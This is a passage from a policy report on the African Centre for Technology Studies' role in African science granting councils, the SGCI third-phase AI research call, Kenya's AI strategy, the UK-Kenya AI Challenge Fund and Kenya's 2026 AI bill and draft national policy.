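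The findings describe no project as an AI project. The closest are digital tools and models: an online database of medical prescriptions in Burkina Faso, sensor-controlled irrigation in Tanzania, a map of hepatitis E risk in Senegal, and a study by Zambia and Mozambique of how climate and environment might affect the spread of COVID-19. Some of these may have used machine learning, but nothing in the descriptions shows it. Namibia is the only one of the 12 whose listed priorities mention AI ("responsibly harnessing Artificial Intelligence").

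### Has ACTS worked with the councils on AI?

ACTS does not appear to have run any project on responsible AI for the councils. It mentions no AI training, guidelines, studies or joint calls in its accounts of its work with them, though AI may have come up in workshops that nobody wrote about.

ACTS classes 20 of the 79 projects, about a quarter, as "emerging technologies" and does not break the category down. Some of the 20 may involve AI, but the label could also cover biotechnology or drones, so calling them all AI projects would be a guess.

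ACTS has also started a fund for councils that want to hold public events on science policy. According to ACTS's *Fund to support STI policy engagement in Africa*, the councils choose the themes, publish recommendations and compare experiences in four online workshops over two years. ACTS doesn't name AI as a theme, but a council could use such an event to discuss AI with companies and the public before its government writes any rules.

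Other organisations have come closer to connecting AI with the granting councils. The International Science Council, a global federation of scientific bodies, won a three-year IDRC grant of more than CAD 1 million to study how AI is changing science systems, especially in the global South. IDRC said the work would be directly relevant to granting councils, and the project is the only item on AI in *Unlocking opportunities*, IDRC's collection of resources about the councils. The Science for Africa Foundation worked with African institutions and research councils on a report about AI and data science in health, which it announced in *Collaborative report unveils the transformative role of Artificial Intelligence and Data Science* (2025).

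The councils have received guidance on research ethics through ACTS's partner, the Association of African Universities. Ramoutar-Prieschl (2025) surveyed people involved in SGCI and drew up a framework to help councils adopt good practice in research ethics. The published abstract does not mention AI, but a council could still build on the framework, since consent, privacy and fair treatment matter whether or not a project uses AI.

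ACTS already mentors researchers through LEPSAI and works on the councils' calls, so it is surprising that the two are not linked. Adding a few of LEPSAI's questions to the review guidelines would take little effort and would reach researchers before they built anything. Yet on its website the ACTS AI Institute describes its partners as researchers, policymakers and innovators, without mentioning the councils specifically.

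### The third phase and its AI stream

AI has a much clearer place in SGCI's third phase, which runs from 2026 to 2030 and includes 20 countries. IDRC, Norway, the FCDO and the Wellcome Trust are contributing CAD 50 million, according to IDRC's *Building stronger science systems*. The money supports STISA-2034, the African Union's science strategy for the years to 2034. A new alliance led by the councils is meant to give them more say over priorities.

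On 3 July 2026 SGCI opened a research call with five streams, one of them for AI and digital technologies. A consortium needs institutions from at least three participating countries, and projects can last up to three years. IDRC's *Supporting STISA 2034* lists funding of CAD 50,000 to CAD 300,000 for each member. IRDR's *Advancing Africa's STI Priorities* (2026), a notice from an international network on disaster research, gives the call's total budget as US$12 million. A consortium can have at most five members, so it could request up to CAD 1.5 million, and the budget would fund only about 11 consortia of that size across all five streams.

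The AI stream has two parts, according to ICTworks. One funds AI tools in fields such as farming, health and education, the scaling of tools that already work, and greater use of AI in research. The other funds training and start-up support. Neither is about studying AI's harms or governance, though applicants should build on the African Union's AI strategy.

Each council pays only for the streams it has chosen, and this choice is its most direct power over AI research. Rwanda's National Council for Science and Technology (NCST) opened all five streams to its researchers, according to its *Supporting STISA 2034*. Malawi chose agriculture and energy, according to the University of Malawi's *SGCI–STISA 2034 Multilateral Research Call*, so a Malawian computer scientist cannot get money from the AI stream.

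The call also requires researchers to declare whether they used generative AI to prepare their application. Full proposals from the shortlisted teams were due on 4 December 2026. SGCI plans to announce the results in February 2027 and expects to approve the awards in May, so the stream has not yet paid for any research.

ACTS has no announced role in the call. The Kenyan notice, the National Research Fund's *SGCI STISA 2034 Multi-Country Research Call*, states that IDRC is funding and managing the competition. In the second phase, by contrast, the ACTS-led consortium helped design calls and drew up the contracts. ACTS may also be ineligible for the research money, since the call is for universities, public research organisations and government institutes, and an intergovernmental think tank does not fit neatly into any of these categories.

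SGCI offered a more natural opportunity for ACTS in February 2026, when it invited applications for a hub to coordinate training for the councils. The subjects in IDRC's *The Science Granting Councils Initiative (SGCI) in sub-Saharan Africa call for proposals* (2026) include AI and digital tools for managing research. IDRC told applicants that intergovernmental organisations could apply, and ACTS has the kind of experience the call asked for. IDRC was due to tell applicants the result by 25 May, but the winner does not appear to be public. The winner would only plan and coordinate the training, because SGCI will hire others to teach.

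### Money, staff and legal powers

The councils differ widely in what they can do. IDRC says that gaps in capacity remain after two phases and "in many cases, have widened", especially among new councils and those with few resources. The hub's grant is at most CAD 500,000 over two and a half years. Split evenly among 20 councils, that is at most CAD 10,000 a year each, although the training has a separate budget.

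A council's budget limits what it can ask of AI researchers as well as how many it can support. A grant of US$29,000 might pay for a student and some data collection, but it leaves little for computing or for an independent test of whether a model is fair. Governments also want visible returns. Minja (2026), in *From research grants to economic value*, reports from an SGCI meeting that the question for funders is now whether grants lead to businesses, better public services and higher productivity. Under that pressure, a council may well choose to fund a farming app over a study of such apps' errors.

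Staffing is another constraint. Uganda's council trained 19 of its people during the second phase, 15 in turning science policy into regulations and only two in managing grants. Judging AI proposals takes different expertise, and universities and companies also want to hire people who have it.

The councils' legal position is often weak too. IDRC lists missing legislation, overlapping roles and poor coordination with other agencies among their problems. Speakers at the 2025 SGCI forum in Accra said councils were moving from funding research to shaping policy, according to Ghana News Agency's *African Science Councils push evidence, innovation and inclusion to drive development* (2025). But advising a ministry does not give a council the power to regulate. Its grant conditions bind only the researchers who accept its money, not a company that sells a chatbot to clinics or a team whose grant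 comes directly from a foreign donor, as AI4D's grants do.

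## What has the centre contributed to AI policy, in Kenya and beyond?

ACTS would like to advise the governments and parliaments that make binding rules for AI. Its AI institute aims to help African Union member states design national AI policies, according to iAfrica. Its work so far has been more modest. It helps run a British-funded programme of AI projects in Kenya and hosts public discussions, and its staff write articles. Other organisations did most of the visible work on Kenya's AI strategy and have been more vocal about the rules that may follow it.

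### The ACTS AI Institute

The institute was ACTS's Digital Economy Programme until it took its new name in January 2025. Its head, Winston Ojenge, helped coordinate the African track of GPAI's mentoring scheme. ACTS's *Africa Marks a Historic Step towards Ethical AI Development* lists five pillars: responsible AI solutions, AI policy and governance, AI and jobs, capacity building, and data science.

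Ogada said at the online launch, which iAfrica dates to 17 July 2025, that the institute would let ACTS do "what we have been doing better, with a wider mandate across the continent". This is fair, because the scholarships, the mentoring and the British-funded programme all began before the institute existed. CIPIT at Strathmore University already had a centre for AI policy, although Mboyah, in *Kenya's Inaugural AI Institute to Advance Innovation, Research*, calls the ACTS institute the first of its kind in Kenya.

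The keynote speaker, European Union diplomat Laurent Bochereau, described an EU research scheme with about €500 million for work with Africa, including a call for generative AI that would serve rural communities and women. ACTS's announcement also mentions models that predict weather and crop yields, and diagnostic tools for rural areas, but it does not name a finished product or a place where anyone uses one.

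### What ACTS has written about AI

ACTS has published little on AI policy and does not appear to have issued a formal policy brief or working paper on the subject. Its two most substantial pieces are articles by Pauline Soy, its communications officer.

In the opinion piece *Making the Case for Africa's Leadership in Responsible AI Development*, Soy assumes that Africa will adopt AI and asks how it should do so. She points to facial recognition software that performs poorly on darker skin and to farming models that don't account for African crops and methods. She also cites a Strathmore report on the continent's weak policy frameworks and scarce data infrastructure. She argues that a country that imports AI also imports the outlook of the people who made it, and she repeats the charge of digital colonialism. She calls for investment in local talent, start-ups and datasets, for better digital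 literacy, and for governance that protects privacy and national control over data.

The diagnosis is reasonable, but the remedy depends on Soy's doubtful claim that Africa's late start in AI is its "greatest strength", because African countries can build ethics in from the beginning. They can do that only with systems they build themselves. As she admits, poor infrastructure makes this hard, and many start-ups will rent American models instead. For rented models, a government needs rules on what it buys and ways to test imported systems, neither of which Soy discusses.

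The other article, Soy's account of a discussion that the institute hosted on 6 May 2025, contains a more specific argument from Ojenge. He wants regulation that does not stifle innovation, and his reasons for regulating include Tesla crashes and a robot that killed a worker in South Korea in 2023 after a sensor fault. But he worries more about jobs. He argues that countries with ageing populations may welcome machines that replace workers, but African countries already have many unemployed young people, and unregulated automation could leave more of them without work. He therefore says leaders should balance productivity with social protection.

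The accidents are weak support for new AI rules, since ordinary workplace and road safety law already deals with much of that danger. The argument about jobs is better because it starts from a real difference between African countries and the richer ones that write most AI rules. Ojenge also says openly that people fear for their income, which Juma thought they usually hide behind talk of safety. But the argument lacks evidence. Soy quotes an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that AI could add $61 billion to $103 billion across African sectors, but she gives no figure for the jobs at risk and names no policy that would protect them. The institute's pillar on AI and jobs would be the obvious place to work these out.

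### Kenya's AI strategy

Kenya launched its national AI strategy on 27 March 2025 at an event attended by more than 500 people, according to BMZ Digital.Global's *Poised to be an AI powerhouse*. The strategy aims to make Kenya a regional leader in AI research and in models made for local needs. Its three pillars are digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation, supported by work on governance, talent, investment and ethics.

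The Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) proposes light regulation at first, with an act of Parliament to follow as AI matures in the country. The early measures include safety standards, a national institute for AI risk and safety, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. Public bodies would also have to assess the ethical impact of their AI systems. Kihaki reported in *AI budget gap raises election preparedness fears* in November 2026 that the government had no dedicated budget for AI. The OECD's entry *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030* (2026) says that nobody had evaluated the strategy by April 2026.

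The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, an international network, ran the drafting, with Timothy Waema of the University of Nairobi as lead consultant. The team studied other countries' strategies, interviewed officials, held focus groups and town hall meetings, and conducted an online survey. People at the early workshops elected a working group, which met six times to advise on the text. Participants in two more workshops, one for public bodies and one for people who work in AI, then reviewed the draft.

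The annex to the strategy lists the people who did this work, none of them from ACTS. CIPIT's director, Melissa Omino, was the legal expert on the technical team, and her colleague Florence Ogonjo was in the working group, along with a researcher from Research ICT Africa. CIPIT and Research ICT Africa hold AI4D policy grants and ACTS does not, so the division of work probably reflects how IDRC had allocated its funds. The acknowledgements thank IDRC and the FCDO, but not ACTS.

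ACTS staff may still have contributed, because the government also thanks unnamed participants in the interviews and focus groups, but no document shows that they did. The closest link came after the launch, when Ogonjo and Brian Omwenga, the strategy's technology expert, spoke at ACTS's discussion in May 2025.

Foreign donors were more involved in the drafting than ACTS was. The EU and Germany paid for it, and the German agency GIZ had four of the 24 seats in the working group, one more than the ministry responsible for the strategy. But the ministry kept control of the steering committee, where it held seven of the eight seats.

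### The UK-Kenya AI Challenge Fund

ACTS runs the UK-Kenya AI Challenge Fund with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The fund pays for joint projects by British and Kenyan institutions. KICTANet, a Kenyan network on technology policy, is also a partner.

The idea for a UK-Kenya AI fund came from a visit that Kenyan policymakers made to Britain in June 2024. According to ACTS's *UK-Kenya AI Challenge Fund*, the visit led to recommendations to create the fund, a framework for governing AI, and a Kenyan AI safety institute modelled on Britain's. The fund started that September with British aid money. ACTS says support is available through direct partnerships between institutions or competitions for project money, and that projects should fall under applied research, ethics and standards, or safety.

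ACTS lists three cohorts of partners but does not publish the fund's budget or how much each project received. The first cohort included two Kenyan universities, Britain's Institute of Development Studies, and a partnership between the Kenyan and British national statistics offices. Dedan Kimathi University of Technology returned in the second cohort, this time with Northumbria University. The only partner in the third is the United States International University-Africa in Nairobi.

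The most interesting project, in the second cohort, brings together Kenya's Judiciary, the ICT ministry and a body that ACTS calls the Regional Centre of Excellence. Mistakes by AI in a court could deprive people of their liberty or property, and EU law treats AI in the administration of justice as high-risk. ACTS does not say what the partners are building, who would use it or how they test it. This is a serious omission because safety is one of the fund's three priorities.

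The project teams met in London on 19 March 2025 to compare progress. ACTS's *How Kenya and the UK are Shaping Responsible AI Innovation* reports that they had trouble fitting diagnostic tools to government protocols and getting the tools officially recognised. They proposed open-source models that follow established standards. Ogada said the time to carry out the projects had been short, and the participants were already discussing what would happen after the funding ended. A detailed public report on these practical regulatory lessons would be more useful to the health ministry than a news item.

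Thiga (2026), in *Shaping the national discourse on artificial intelligence*, counts the fund among the main sources of money for AI research in Kenya, most of which comes from abroad. The fund's effect on policy is harder to identify. The national strategy includes an AI safety institute, as the visitors to Britain had recommended, but they made that recommendation before ACTS began running the fund. Soy calls the fund a "notable impact" of ACTS's relationship with Parliament through John Kiarie, who chairs its committee on communication and information, but does not explain what Kiarie or ACTS did to bring it about.

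### The AI bill and the draft national policy

Kenya moved towards a binding law sooner than its strategy had suggested. In early 2026 Karen Nyamu, a senator, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Bill. According to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026), the bill centred on an independent AI Commissioner, whom the president would choose from three candidates nominated by the Public Service Commission. The commissioner could register AI systems, audit them and investigate complaints. Offenders would face fines of up to five million shillings or a share of their turnover, and up to two years in prison for offences such as harmful deepfakes.

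Ngugi (2026) reported in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* that the Senate's technology committee rejected the bill in October. The committee thought that heavy fines, criminal penalties and constant compliance work would drive local developers out of a young market. Ngugi finds the concern reasonable, since most Kenyan AI companies are start-ups that adapt open-source tools on thin margins, but adds that the country still has no dedicated AI law. The main protection is the Data Protection Act of 2019, which limits fully automated decisions about people.

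On 4 December 2026, Whitehead (2026) reported in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* that the committee had recommended the Senate go no further with the bill. The committee wants a national policy first. Work on one began in November 2025, according to CIPIT's *Contextualising the AI Bill 2026 within Kenya's Evolving AI Governance Ecosystem*, and the government opened a draft to public comment in July 2026 (allAfrica, *Kenya*, 2026). In the draft, the government promises local data centres and computing power so that Kenya depends less on foreign systems. The policy would also require AI platforms to keep data generated in Kenya under Kenyan law, as the journalist Moses Ogada (2026) explains in *State tightens rules on AI use of Kenyans' data*.

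ACTS does not appear to have published a submission on either the bill or the draft policy, though several other groups did. KICTANet, its partner in the UK-Kenya fund, wrote a memorandum on the bill. Amnesty International Kenya's *AI Bill- Child Online Protection Memorandum* (2026), written with the Watoto Watch Network, objected that the bill had no provision to protect children. CIPESA, which works on internet policy in eastern and southern Africa, asked for stronger human rights safeguards in the policy and closer alignment with regional and international frameworks (Kambua, *CIPESA Urges Kenya to Align and Strengthen Its Draft AI Policy*, 2026). ACTS may have given advice in private, but it has been strikingly quiet in public about Kenya's first serious attempt at an AI law, given that the centre's founder reportedly drafted the country's patent bill.

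### Work with African Union bodies

Outside Kenya, ACTS has taken part in talks about guidelines that the African Union's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, is preparing for responsible AI in particular sectors. The agency and AI4D organised a session on the guidelines in Lusaka in September 2025, and ACTS announced Ojenge as a panellist. He was to speak about ethics, accountability and local relevance, drawing on what the AI4D mentors had learned. His place on the panel does not show that ACTS wrote any of the guidelines.

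Brando Okolo, AUDA-NEPAD's head of science, technology and innovation, also spoke at the institute's launch and asked it to look at how African languages could feature in its work. ACTS has a network of about 80 AI scholars and researchers at 22 universities in 18 countries. Some may one day advise their governments, though ACTS does not give an example of one who has.

### African standards or adapted European ones?

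ACTS's main position on AI policy is that Africa needs its own standards, and LEPSAI's planned toolbox is based on the same idea. The reasons, set out in Soy's articles, are that imported systems fit African conditions badly and that borrowed rules may neglect African priorities such as jobs. At the May 2025 discussion, Kiarie warned that Africans who do not shape AI could end up on "digital plantations", consuming what others produce.

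The alternative is to start from existing rules and adapt them. Onunga (2026) makes the most careful case for this in *Bridging global and local influences*. Onunga, a lecturer at Turkana University College in Kenya, compared the EU's AI Act of 2024 with Kenya's strategy and bill to see what Kenya had copied and what it had adapted.

| | EU AI Act | Kenya's 2025 strategy | Kenya's 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
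| Legal force | Binding | None | Binding if enacted |
| Risk levels | Unacceptable, high, limited, minimal | No formal levels, but concern about sectors such as health, justice and finance | Same four as the EU |
| Duties for high-risk AI | Assessment before sale, quality management, technical records, later monitoring | Ethical impact assessments, largely advisory | Human rights assessments, five years of operating logs, audits |
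| Supervision | Well-resourced authorities | Admits a shortage of expertise | New AI Commissioner |

Onunga concludes that the bill took its structure from Europe and adapted many of the duties. He approves of the method, because global principles such as human oversight are useful as long as a country can carry them out. He does not want Kenya to copy the EU's checks before sale, which need more trained auditors, testing facilities and well-funded regulators than Kenya has. He wants the commissioner to begin with digital finance, health and public services. He also advised finishing the national policy before passing the law, and the Senate committee has now recommended the same order.

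Others disagree about how much Kenya should borrow from global standards. Joseph Onyango (2026), in the Strathmore policy brief *Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026*, treats the bill's close match with nine such standards as an achievement. The law firm Bowmans, in *Kenya* (2026), accepts that the bill reflects international norms but questions its scope and proportionality. An opinion piece in The Standard, *Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill should encourage innovation, not suffocate it*, warns that a student with a small coding project could face rules designed for billion-dollar companies.

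Onunga's position is closer to ACTS's than their language suggests, since both reject wholesale copying. But Onunga starts from clauses that a legislator can keep, amend or delete, while ACTS has not published a standard to compare with them. His approach is therefore more useful to a government that has to write rules soon.

The case for African standards is strongest where European law has little to offer. One such area is mass unemployment, which concerns Ojenge, although labour and welfare policy could do more about it than a technical standard. Another is knowledge that belongs to a community. Muchiri (2025), in *A Review of Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030*, criticises the strategy for treating local communities only as sources of data and users of finished products, when they also create and look after knowledge. She notes that exclusive rights over a compilation of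 African languages have already restricted further research. The strategy recognises intellectual property but omits customary law, under which communities govern what they hold in common. A standard would give "African-centred" a meaning lawmakers could use if it set out who may consent to the use of a community's language or medical knowledge, and who should share in the proceeds.
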